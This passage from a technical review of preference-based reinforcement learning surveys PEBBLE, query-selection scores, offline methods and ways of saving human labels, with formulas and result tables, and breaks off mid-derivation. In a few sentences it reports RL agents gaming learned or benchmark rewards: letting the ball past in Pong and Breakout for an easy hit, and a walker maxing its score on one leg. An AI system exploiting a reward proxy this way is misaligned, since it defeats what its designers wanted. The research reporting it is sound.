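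The results for human labels were less favourable in this study. Contractors' labels worked better than the scripted teacher's only on Beamrider, about as well on most games, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, which had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of their attempts to help also backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which do not affect the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart.

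In 2017, the same habit of rewarding apparent progress had helped the agent in Enduro. Human shaping can therefore improve or distort a reward, and it is hard to predict which. The test also favours the scripted teacher, because the game score determines both the teacher's answers and the agent's final mark.

The choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the number of labels. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the 2017 algorithm with a *deep Q-network*, which learns from stored experience. Without demonstrations, and with scripted labels in both studies, the scores were:

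| Game | 2017 algorithm, 3,300 labels | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 labels | Deep Q-network, 3,400 labels | Deep Q-network, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On Beamrider and Enduro, changing the learning algorithm made far more difference than roughly doubling the number of labels. A claim that one method needs fewer labels than another is therefore hard to interpret if the two use different learning algorithms.

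### PEBBLE

PEBBLE keeps the basic loop and makes three main changes to it. The first is a period of exploration before anyone answers a question. A random policy produces clips that all look like twitching, which are hard to judge and contain little information. PEBBLE instead rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert.$$

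Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all stored states. If the Hopper has mostly been lying on its front, another such state has close neighbours and earns a low reward, while a state halfway through a backwards fall has distant neighbours and earns a high one. Maximising this reward leads the agent to experience a wider range of states. The agent explores this way for 10,000 steps, so the first behaviours people compare are more varied and more coherent.

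The second change is *off-policy* learning, which reuses old experience instead of discarding it. PEBBLE uses an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which stores every step in a *replay buffer* and draws random samples from it for training. A network $Q$ learns to estimate the return that follows each action, by moving $Q(s_t, a_t)$ closer to

$$r_t + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the stored reward and $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ is the current estimate of the value of the next state (with a bonus for keeping the policy varied). The agent can learn from each step many times, so it needs less practice.

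However, the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose an early model gave the Hopper 0.8 for leaning backwards, and later comparisons reduced this to −0.2. The buffer would still contain thousands of steps marked 0.8, and the agent would keep learning from them. PEBBLE's third change is to recalculate every stored reward each time the reward model is updated. This takes some computing but no human time or new experience.

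Ibarz and colleagues had already done something equivalent on Atari. Their program calculated rewards with the current reward model whenever it drew a sample from the buffer, instead of storing them there. PEBBLE's contribution was to apply this approach to simulated robots and combine it with early exploration.

### How many labels PEBBLE needed

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks from DeepMind Control, with 400, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels and ten runs per setting. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. For comparison, they updated the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. With up to 2,100 labels, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

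Relabelling significantly improved performance on the four-legged walking task, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the updated 2017 method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

The robot-arm tasks from Meta-world needed far more labels. Four of them, including closing a drawer and opening a window, had budgets of 2,500 to 10,000. The two hardest were sweeping an object into a hole, with a budget of 25,000, and opening a drawer, with 50,000. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward on all six tasks, but the larger budgets are practical only for a scripted teacher.

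The experiments with human feedback used far fewer comparisons. Lee and colleagues used 50 to teach the Hopper to do a backflip, 50 to teach a pole on a cart to swing round, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. A two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's own reward had learned to walk on one leg while achieving the maximum score. With 200 human comparisons, it walked on both.

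Earlier work trained an agent to do a backflip with 900 comparisons, and PEBBLE did so with 50. Both teams answered the questions themselves, and neither measured the quality of the flips or looked for the smallest number of comparisons that would work. The ratio of 900 to 50 is therefore not a reliable measure of how many comparisons one method needs relative to the other.

### What "less than 1%" measures

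Christiano and colleagues wrote that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. This figure is easy to mistake for a measure of human effort. For an Atari game, it comes from the following calculation:

$$\frac{5{,}500 \text{ comparisons} \times 2 \text{ clips} \times 25 \text{ steps}}{50{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps of practice}} = 0.55\%.$$

Human effort affects only the numerator of the percentage. If the agent practised for 100 million steps with the same 5,500 answers, the percentage would halve, but people would have done the same amount of work. Similarly, OpenAI reported that the Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning to backflip, whereas a person spent less than an hour answering questions.

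A method that needs fewer labels can have a larger share of the agent's experience judged. In PEBBLE's two-legged walking task, the most comparisons allowed was 1,400, each between two 50-step clips, for a total of 140,000 steps of video. A program standing in for a person judged 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps, so it reached the limit after about 200,000 steps. The clips it judged were equal in length to about 70% of the agent's experience in that period, although some may have overlapped. This percentage is much higher than on Atari, despite about a quarter as many labels, because the agent needed far less practice.

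The percentage shows that a reward model can replace constant supervision. The need for that supervision was the main obstacle in 2017, because no one could score all 50 million steps of an Atari run. But the number of comparisons and the time each one takes are more useful to someone deciding whether to use a method.

### PEBBLE's role today

PEBBLE quickly became a standard point of comparison. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the same laboratory, compared it with an updated version of the 2017 method, giving both the same early exploration and the same rule for choosing questions. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm, which suggests that off-policy learning with relabelling accounts for much of its advantage. Both methods often did badly when the scripted teacher gave wrong answers. The benchmark also tested PEBBLE with labelling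 rates that fell, rose or stayed constant over training. The schedule made little difference on most tasks, so the declining rate used in 2017 is not essential.

By 2026, PEBBLE is mainly a reference point. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) begins its review of online methods with PEBBLE and treats later work as improvements in exploration, in handling wrong answers and in using ties. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares its method, which learns from ratings, with PEBBLE and also takes the standard soft actor-critic code for its online experiments from PEBBLE. With simulated feedback and five runs per method, its method achieved a higher average return than PEBBLE on all six DeepMind Control tasks, for example 737 against 246 on two-legged walking.

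Newer comparison-based methods did not always beat PEBBLE in the same tests. In the four-legged running task, PEBBLE averaged 215, while its successors SURF (2022) and QPA (2024) averaged 120 and 63. But PEBBLE's standard deviation was 234, so five runs are too few to rank the three confidently.

Other recent studies compare their methods only with PEBBLE's successors. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train an agent that also learns to predict the effects of its actions. While labels are available, it considers possible action sequences and chooses one that combines a high predicted return with high uncertainty, so that it explores unfamiliar behaviour. When the label budget runs out, the agent switches to an ordinary learned policy.

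UBP2 achieved an average success rate of 76% on ten Meta-world tasks, measured throughout one million training steps. RUNE and MRN, two older methods without such planning, averaged 61% and 62%. A version of UBP2 that planned ahead but ignored uncertainty, and also lacked UBP2's rule for choosing which pairs to ask about, averaged 63%, so planning ahead alone brought almost no benefit. Using uncertainty to guide the planning, still without that rule, raised the average to 69%. About half of the gain therefore came from seeking out uncertain behaviour while labels were arriving, whereas PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before the first label. The other half came from the choice of pairs.

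## Choosing which pairs to ask about

A thousand recorded clips make 499,500 possible pairs, and a person might judge a few hundred of them. Choosing pairs at random wastes some of those answers. If the reward model already gives a 99% probability to the clip the person chooses, the answer changes the predicted rewards very little, because the gradient is scaled by the prediction error, which is only 0.01.

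A pair on which the model predicts 50% has a much stronger effect, but it isn't necessarily more useful. A good selection rule has to distinguish between two reasons for that prediction. The model may have seen too little behaviour of that kind, in which case the person's answer is informative. But the two clips may also be so similar that the person could choose either, and then the answer is close to random.

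### Scoring a pair

The usual procedure is to draw many candidate pairs from the recorded behaviour, score each one and ask about the highest scorers. The oldest score for neural reward models is *ensemble disagreement*, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Each of $M$ reward models predicts a probability $P_m$ that the person will prefer the first clip, and the score is the variance of these predictions around their average $\bar P$:

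$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(P_m - \bar P)^2.$$

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the answer is. For a probability $p$ it is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The entropy rule scores each pair by $h(\bar P)$.

*Information gain* starts from the same entropy and subtracts the part that would remain even if the program knew which reward model was right:

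$$h(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m h(P_m).$$

The subtracted term is large when every model predicts that the two options are almost equally likely to be preferred. The person is likely to find such pairs hard to compare too, so this rule tends not to select them.

The three scores can select three different pairs. Suppose three equally credible reward models make these predictions:

| Pair | Predictions | Variance | Entropy | Information gain |
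|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | **1.00** | 0 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.30 | **0.045** | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.034 | 0.58 | **0.21** |

The entropy rule selects pair A, where no answer could show that one model is better than another. The disagreement rule selects pair B, where the predictions are furthest apart. The information gain rule selects pair C, even though all three models predict that the person will probably choose the first clip. Two of the models give the second clip a probability of 1%, so if the person chooses it, the credibility of the third model rises from 33% to 95%. On pair B, the same answer would raise it only to 58%.

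All three scores concern what the program will learn about the reward or the person's answer. The *expected value of information* concerns how much better the agent will perform as a result. For a question with possible answers $y$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(\pi) \mid y]\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(\pi)],$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$. The first term is the return the agent can expect if it chooses its policy after hearing the answer, and the second is what it can expect without asking. Suppose the reward models disagree about whether it is worse for the Hopper to fall on its front or its back. The answer has a positive information gain, but if the best policy never falls, its value is zero.

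Christiano and colleagues described this as the ideal rule and left it to later work. Calculating it exactly would mean finding a new best policy for each possible answer to each candidate pair, which is far too slow with neural networks.

### Designing a whole batch

If a program selects the ten highest-scoring pairs at once, it may ask nearly the same question ten times. *Optimal experimental design*, a branch of statistics, avoids this by scoring a set of questions together. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies it to rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

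Write $x$ for the difference between two trajectories' feature totals. A matrix $V$ records which differences people have already judged. It starts as $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, and each comparison adds $xx^\top$. The region of plausible weights is an ellipsoid that shrinks in volume as the determinant of $V$ grows, so the program looks for the set of questions that maximises

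$$\log\det\Big(V + \sum_x n_x\, xx^\top\Big),$$

where $n_x$ is the number of times it asks about each pair.

For example, suppose a backflip reward has two features, spin and height, and $\lambda = 2$. After eight comparisons between trajectories that differ by one unit of spin, $V$ has 10 and 2 on its diagonal. Another comparison of the same kind would multiply the determinant by 1.1, but one between trajectories that differ by one unit of height would multiply it by 1.5. The program therefore asks about height. This score doesn't depend on the predicted answers, so the program can plan a batch before anyone has answered. The drawback is that the batch may include pairs with an obvious winner.

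In the full algorithm, the agent first collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them, until asking about all of them would increase the determinant by a set factor. The program then builds a batch of questions one at a time, always adding the one that increases the determinant most. It stops when the batch is as informative, by this measure, as asking about every collected pair once. Several people can answer the batch in parallel.

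Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's total shortfall relative to the best policy grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round is therefore about a tenth as large. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the known features, that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

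The guarantee covers the agent's performance, not the number of labels saved. In the worst case, any method that achieves this rate needs a number of answers proportional to the number of rounds. The evidence for savings comes from ten runs of an easy task, balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated preferences rather than human judgments. Optimal design reached the highest performance and needed far fewer comparisons than the same algorithm without it.

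### When selection fails to help

Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based selection helped PEBBLE on a hard task but not on easy ones. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained offline agents on seven robot-arm tasks from Meta-World with ten comparisons each. Disagreement did worse than random selection on four of the seven tasks, and its average score was 57, compared with 58 for random selection.

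One possible reason is that an ensemble of three or five networks estimates uncertainty poorly. Training more networks is slow, so *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a way to generate many plausible reward models without training each one. A small reward network for the Hopper has about 5,000 weights, but most of the useful variation between networks lies along far fewer directions. The method finds 200 such directions by tracking how the weights move during a short initial training run, then keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along them. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard formula for revising an estimate and its uncertainty when a new measurement arrives. The program can then draw 100 reward models from the distribution.

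They compared this method with four other ways of estimating uncertainty, on 12 offline datasets with 60 simulated comparisons each. On average across the datasets, it predicted unseen answers at least as well as the alternatives, and it trained about five times faster than an ensemble. Of the scores used to choose pairs (information gain, disagreement and entropy), only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five methods.

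Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the learned rewards, all the methods that selected their questions produced policies of similar quality, equal to or slightly below those trained on the true reward. The measured benefits are therefore limited to more accurate predictions from the same 60 answers and less computing time.

### Asking about what the agent does now

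Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. PEBBLE draws candidate pairs from its replay buffer. When the Hopper has learned to hop, the buffer still contains thousands of steps of early flailing, and the reward models may disagree most about those. A person's answer about those steps makes the reward model more accurate overall, but the improvement is only on behaviour that the agent has abandoned.

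To check whether this happens, they ran PEBBLE on a simple task in which a point moves across a square towards a goal. They plotted the selected clips alongside the places the current policy was visiting. Random selection and selection by disagreement both often chose clips from elsewhere. Choosing only recent clips made learning much faster.

Their remedy, QPA, makes two small changes to PEBBLE. The program draws questions only from the latest trajectories, and the agent trains on a mixture of recent experience and samples from the whole store, so that it practises more on the kind of behaviour people have just judged. Performance on walking and running tasks fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store, even though older behaviour may include something good that the agent has forgotten.

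This supports their explanation, though QPA did not beat PEBBLE in the 2026 rating study's tests on four-legged running.

Recency is also only a rough guide to what the current policy does. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents PoLiCER, a method that selects clips by how likely the current policy is to produce them. An old clip can still be selected if it resembles the agent's current behaviour.

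Heo and colleagues also identify a drawback of choosing pairs close to the current policy. The answers cover only a narrow range of behaviour, so the reward model overfits the early ones and the agent overestimates how well it is doing. To counter this, PoLiCER sometimes resets the reward model and the network that estimates future returns, using that network's outputs to decide what to reset. Heo and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed earlier methods on movement and robot-arm tasks.

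*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same narrowness in a different way. The agent explores poorly covered behaviour close to its current policy, and the queries then mix familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. This seems a sensible compromise, because the agent's next policy will probably be close to its current one, and the reward model needs to be accurate for both.

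### Asking what would change the best policy

In offline learning, the agent has no current behaviour to ask about. OPRIDE instead looks for questions that affect which policy is best, which brings it closer to the expected value of information. It trains several reward models and, for each one, a *value function* $V$ that estimates the return a good policy could collect under that model. It then selects the pair of trajectories that maximises

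$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are two of the models. Suppose model $i$ values two trajectories at 9 and 4, and model $j$ values them at 5 and 8. The score is $|4 - (-4)| = 8$, because the models disagree strongly about which trajectory is better. If model $j$ valued them at 6 and 1, the score would be 0. The models would still assign different values, but they would agree on how much better the first trajectory is.

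With this rule, the average on the seven tasks was 83, compared with 58 for random selection and 57 for disagreement. On a set of ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65 with ten comparisons per task, while the best earlier method averaged 57. The earlier methods sometimes needed several times as many comparisons to match OPRIDE.

Those scores need a baseline, because an offline agent can do fairly well just by staying close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained agents with every reward set to zero. The table compares these agents with OPRIDE and with OPRL, an older method that selects pairs by disagreement:

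| Task | Every reward zero | OPRL, 10 comparisons | OPRIDE, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE's ten answers clearly helped on the sweeping task, but on the pushing task they added less than two points to what the agent scored with no reward. OPRL's ten answers made the agent much worse on three of the four tasks, so a poorly chosen set of comparisons can be worse than none.

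UBP2, the online method that plans ahead, also favours questions about good behaviour. It ranks pairs from all its stored experience by a score that rises with predicted reward and uncertainty. A pair showing two ways of collapsing therefore scores low, even if the reward models disagree about it.

Nabail and colleagues found that this rule beat both disagreement and entropy on difficult robot-arm tasks. The entropy rule averaged a success rate of only 0.1% on opening a door. Switching off UBP2's pair selection lowered its success rate on all ten tasks, but more than a third of the total loss came from sweeping an object into a hole. Success on that task fell from 36% to 11%, and results varied widely between runs. The label budget was the same with and without the rule, so the experiment measured faster learning, not how many labels the rule saves.

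### Creating a situation worth asking about

Sometimes no recorded pair differs in a feature that matters to the person. If every route on a delivery robot's map is paved, comparing routes won't show whether the customer minds the robot crossing grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the program change the simulated environment as well as the behaviour in it.

CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the length of a route and the distance it covers on each surface. It maintains a probability distribution over the weights $w$ and creates each question as follows:

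1. Propose an environment, such as a map with some paved streets changed to grass.
2. Draw many sets of weights from the distribution and keep a few that differ as much as possible.
3. For each set, find the best trajectory in this environment if those weights were correct.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keep the best pair.
5. Use the result to propose a more promising environment, repeat, and finally ask about the best pair found in any of them.

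Here the information gain is $H(w) - \mathbb{E}[H(w \mid \text{answer})]$, the expected decrease in the entropy $H$ of the distribution over weights. It is the same quantity as before, calculated from uncertainty about the weights instead of uncertainty about the answer.

In a user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One task was to move a cup across a table without passing over electronics, and the other was to deliver food without crossing asphalt roads. Tung and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward correlated with the intended one:

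| Method | Table task, median | Delivery task, median |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories based on the current average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages in this table were statistically significant except its advantage over random trajectories on the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer and less mentally demanding.

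Six answers were enough because the table task had only four features and the delivery task five, all defined in advance. A neural reward model would have to learn its own features. The researchers also told participants which preference to act on, so the study shows that CRED can recover a clear, assigned preference. People who are still working out what they want may answer less consistently.

In the study's simulations, random trajectories in random environments did at least as well as CRED on the delivery task. They did worse with people, probably because the routes did not have to reach the destination and were hard to make sense of. A simulated teacher can add up the rewards of an aimless route as easily as those of a sensible one, so tests with simulated teachers will tend to overrate questions that people find confusing.

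### Letting people choose and compare groups

The interface determines what a person can be asked and how much information each answer provides. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people compare groups of clips instead of single pairs. A program sorts the agent's recent behaviour into clusters of similar clips and displays them as a ring, with larger clusters on the outside and single clips on the inside. The person selects two groups, watches them side by side, removes any clip that doesn't belong and chooses the better group. Lines across the ring show which clips the person has already compared and which comparisons the program suggests.

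The suggestions extend ensemble disagreement to groups. Each pair of groups has the score

$$\frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\, v_{\text{within}}},$$

where $v_{\text{between}}$ is the average disagreement about pairs with one clip from each group, $v_{\text{within}}$ is the average disagreement about pairs inside a group, and $r$ is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller. The program therefore prefers two groups of similar size that are each uniform but hard for the reward models to rank against each other.

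Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work tried to teach the Hopper to move to the right, with 21 minutes of labelling in each interface. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pair preferences. Agents trained on the group preferences scored 1,043 on average and those trained on the pair preferences scored 648, but with only ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient but harder to use.

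The 86.7% refers to recorded preferences, not to the number of questions people answered. When someone prefers a group of five clips to a group of three, the program records five preferences, pairing the clips so that each appears at least once. These five come from a single judgement, so they probably contain less information than five separate answers. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried recording all fifteen possible pairs, but the agents often got stuck with poor policies. Comparing label budgets across studies therefore requires checking whether each recorded "preference" is a separate human decision.

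Simulations of the same interface suggest that the choice of groups matters more than their size. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, groups chosen by disagreement produced worse agents than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen to cover the whole range from bad to good behaviour produced better agents than pairs, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. The simulated user chose these groups by their true returns, which a real person can only estimate by watching.

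A person who knows the goal can choose comparisons to suit it. If they only tell the Hopper that standing is better than lying down, it learns to stand still. They also need to compare crawling forwards with lying still, even when the reward models already agree about that pair. The researchers used the interface this way to teach the Hopper a double backflip in 34 minutes, from 1,032 recorded preferences.

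## Using unlabelled data and prior knowledge to save labels

Even when the questions are well chosen, a reward network that starts from random weights has to learn from the same few answers what a fall looks like, which joint angles usually occur together, and whether the person wants a backflip or a hop. Only the last of these requires a person. Unlabelled clips, earlier tasks, a rough reward or a pretrained model can supply much of the rest, so the comparisons are needed only for what remains uncertain. If that information narrowed the choice to eight reward functions, three perfectly chosen comparisons, answered without mistakes, could identify the right one.

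PEBBLE's exploration phase uses unlabelled experience, but only to produce more varied clips. Later methods use this kind of information in the reward model itself, but they need extra data, extra computation or an assumption that may be false.

### Labelling clips automatically

The cheapest extra source is the store of clips that nobody has judged. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added two techniques to PEBBLE to make use of it. The first is *pseudo-labelling*. The reward model predicts the answers to unlabelled pairs, and the program trains on a prediction as if it were a person's answer, provided the predicted probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

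$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on human labels} + \lambda \cdot \text{loss on pseudo-labels with } \max(\hat P, 1 - \hat P) > \tau.$$

The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires the two predicted returns to differ by at least 4.6.

The second technique trims both clips in a pair to the same shorter length, starting at a random point in each, and keeps the original answer. One answer then yields many slightly different training examples. Trimming probably also makes the pseudo-labels more useful. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.99 on the full clips, using that answer as a label produces a gradient of only 0.01 on each reward. The model may be less certain about the trimmed clips, in which case the same label changes the rewards more.

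With 400 scripted labels, SURF learned to open a window as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On a two-legged walking task with 100 labels, each technique helped on its own, and combining them helped most. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance.

Pseudo-labels take only some computing to produce, but they can reinforce the model's mistakes. If ten answers have led a reward model to treat any fast movement as good, its confident predictions will repeat the error thousands of times. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that this happened when they gave SURF ten labels on a Hopper dataset. It scored 9.3, compared with 36.5 for the same ten labels without SURF. Trimming clips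 can also make an answer wrong, for example if a person chose a backflip for its landing and the program cuts the landing off.

Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, avoids the feedback loop by taking pseudo-labels from outside the reward model. It converts each clip into a list of numbers with S3D, a video network pretrained on a large collection of clips of everyday human activities. Clips that show similar movement should get similar numbers. VOTP then matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones by *optimal transport*. It divides a fixed amount of weight among all possible matches, giving weight $\mu_{iu}$ to the match between labelled clip $i$ and unlabelled clip $u$. Every labelled clip has the same total weight, and so does every unlabelled clip. Within those limits, VOTP puts as much weight as it can on matches between similar clips.

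Suppose a person preferred clip $w$ to clip $l$. The evidence that they would also prefer unlabelled clip $a$ to unlabelled clip $b$ is

$$\mu_{wa}\,\mu_{lb} - \mu_{wb}\,\mu_{la}.$$

The first product is large when $a$ resembles the winner and $b$ the loser, and the second is large when $a$ resembles the loser and $b$ the winner. With only these four clips, $\mu_{wa}$ and $\mu_{lb}$ might be 0.4 and the other two weights 0.1. The difference is then 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, and dividing by the maximum of 0.25 gives a normalised score of 0.6. With more labelled pairs, the program adds up the evidence from all of them and discards unlabelled pairs whose score is too close to zero.

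The table shows four of the eight offline datasets in the study. Each method had ten comparisons, and SURF and VOTP also had thousands of unlabelled pairs. The first two rows are D4RL scores, where 100 is roughly expert level, and the last two are Meta-World success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
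| Walker2d, medium-replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Opening a door | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Sliding a plate | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 56.0 |

The matching step contributed to these results, since simpler rules, such as copying the label of the most similar pair, did worse. Networks pretrained on single images also generally did worse than networks pretrained on video, which capture movement as well as appearance.

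VOTP also worked on a physical robot arm, using five human comparisons for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten, compared with five of ten on each task when the reward model was trained on the labels alone. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the learned rewards also differed. The model trained on labels alone gave high rewards to part of a failed attempt to lift the banana, while VOTP's model did not.

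In place of labels, VOTP needs a rendered video of every clip and a video network that can detect whatever the person cares about. Changes to lighting and backgrounds made little difference in the tests. A preference about something barely visible, such as how hard the gripper squeezes, would be harder to learn, because the network can barely distinguish two clips that differ only in that respect. Luu and colleagues warn that the network's biases may carry over into the reward and the policy.

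### Earlier tasks and rough rewards

A robot that can already open windows and drawers has experience that should help with a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier Meta-World tasks, using a technique called *meta-learning*. It looks for starting weights $\psi$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big),$$

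where $L$ is the usual preference loss, $D_i$ holds the comparisons for task $i$, and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The expression inside the outer loss is the set of weights after one step of training on task $i$. The starting weights therefore don't need to be right about any task, as long as a little training makes them right.

On a new task, the program resets the model to these starting weights each time answers arrive, then refits it to all the answers so far. This worked better than continuing from the latest weights.

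Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new robot-arm tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets, for example 500 comparisons instead of 10,000. The agents still performed as well as agents trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. But these budgets exclude the comparisons used in pretraining, which a program generated from the built-in rewards of the ten earlier tasks. Someone without related tasks and a source of labels for them would have to collect both first.

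Pretraining on earlier tasks can also encourage steps that a new task doesn't need. When people taught the robot to close a window, the pretrained model helped and PEBBLE failed completely. When they taught it to close a door, PEBBLE made real progress because the robot could slam its arm into the door, whereas the pretrained model encouraged it to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

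Prior knowledge can also take the form of a rough reward. Someone who cannot write a complete reward for a robot arm can often write part of one, such as minus the distance between the hand and the object. *Residual Reward Models* keeps this prior reward $r^0$ fixed and learns only a correction $r'$ from comparisons:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s, a, r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The program rescales the prior to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, limits the correction to between −1 and 1, and fits the sum of the two to the answers in the usual way. The researchers tried hand-written priors, priors that the language model GPT-5 wrote as code from a task description, and priors learned from demonstrations.

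Agents trained on a hand-written prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time at pressing a button and unlocking a door, but reached 100% on both tasks with the learned correction. Keeping the prior separate was important. When the researchers continued training a demonstration-trained reward network on comparisons, success at pressing the button stalled at 20%, whereas it reached 100% when they used the same network as a fixed prior.

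The full label schedule provided 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. With only five comparisons every 5,000 steps, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents with hand-written or GPT-5 priors stayed at 85% or more. Priors learned from demonstrations were less reliable with so few labels, because the demonstrations covered only a small part of what the robot might do. In a window-opening test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, an agent with a hand-written prior also learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often.

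The agent learned to press the button even when the researchers reversed the prior's sign, because the correction network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn that low values are good. But the size of the correction is limited, so if the prior rates one state more than 2 points above another, no number of answers can reverse their order.

Wrong labels were more harmful. With 10% of the labels wrong, adding the hand-written prior raised success at pressing the button from 16% to 99%. With 15% wrong, it raised success from 2% to only 46%. The comparisons correct the prior, so they have to be mostly right.

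### Learning how the world works before asking

Much of what an agent has to learn doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Which movements lead from a crouch to a backflip is a fact about the Hopper's body, and recorded behaviour can reveal it without labels or rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* builds an offline method, FB-PbRL, on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Train two networks on unlabelled recordings. The *backward* network turns a state $s'$ into a list of numbers $B(s')$. The *forward* network turns the current state, an action and a task vector $z$ into a list of the same length, $F(s,a,z)$. Training adjusts them until $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ estimates how often the agent will visit $s'$ if it takes action $a$ and then follows the policy for task $z$. Later visits count for less, and the estimate is relative to how common $s'$ is in the recordings.
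2. Represent a task by a single vector. For a known reward $r$, the vector would be the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the recordings. Adding up visits times rewards then gives the expected return of an action as $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, so the agent can choose the action with the highest value without any further training.
3. Search for the vector that best explains people's comparisons, since the reward is unknown.
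4. Continue training both networks and the policy together with the vector, so that they specialise in the task.

The third step is possible because the first keeps the numbers in $B$ uncorrelated and on the same scale. The reward of a state is then simply $B(s)^\top z$. If $B(\sigma)$ is the average of $B(s)$ over a clip, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

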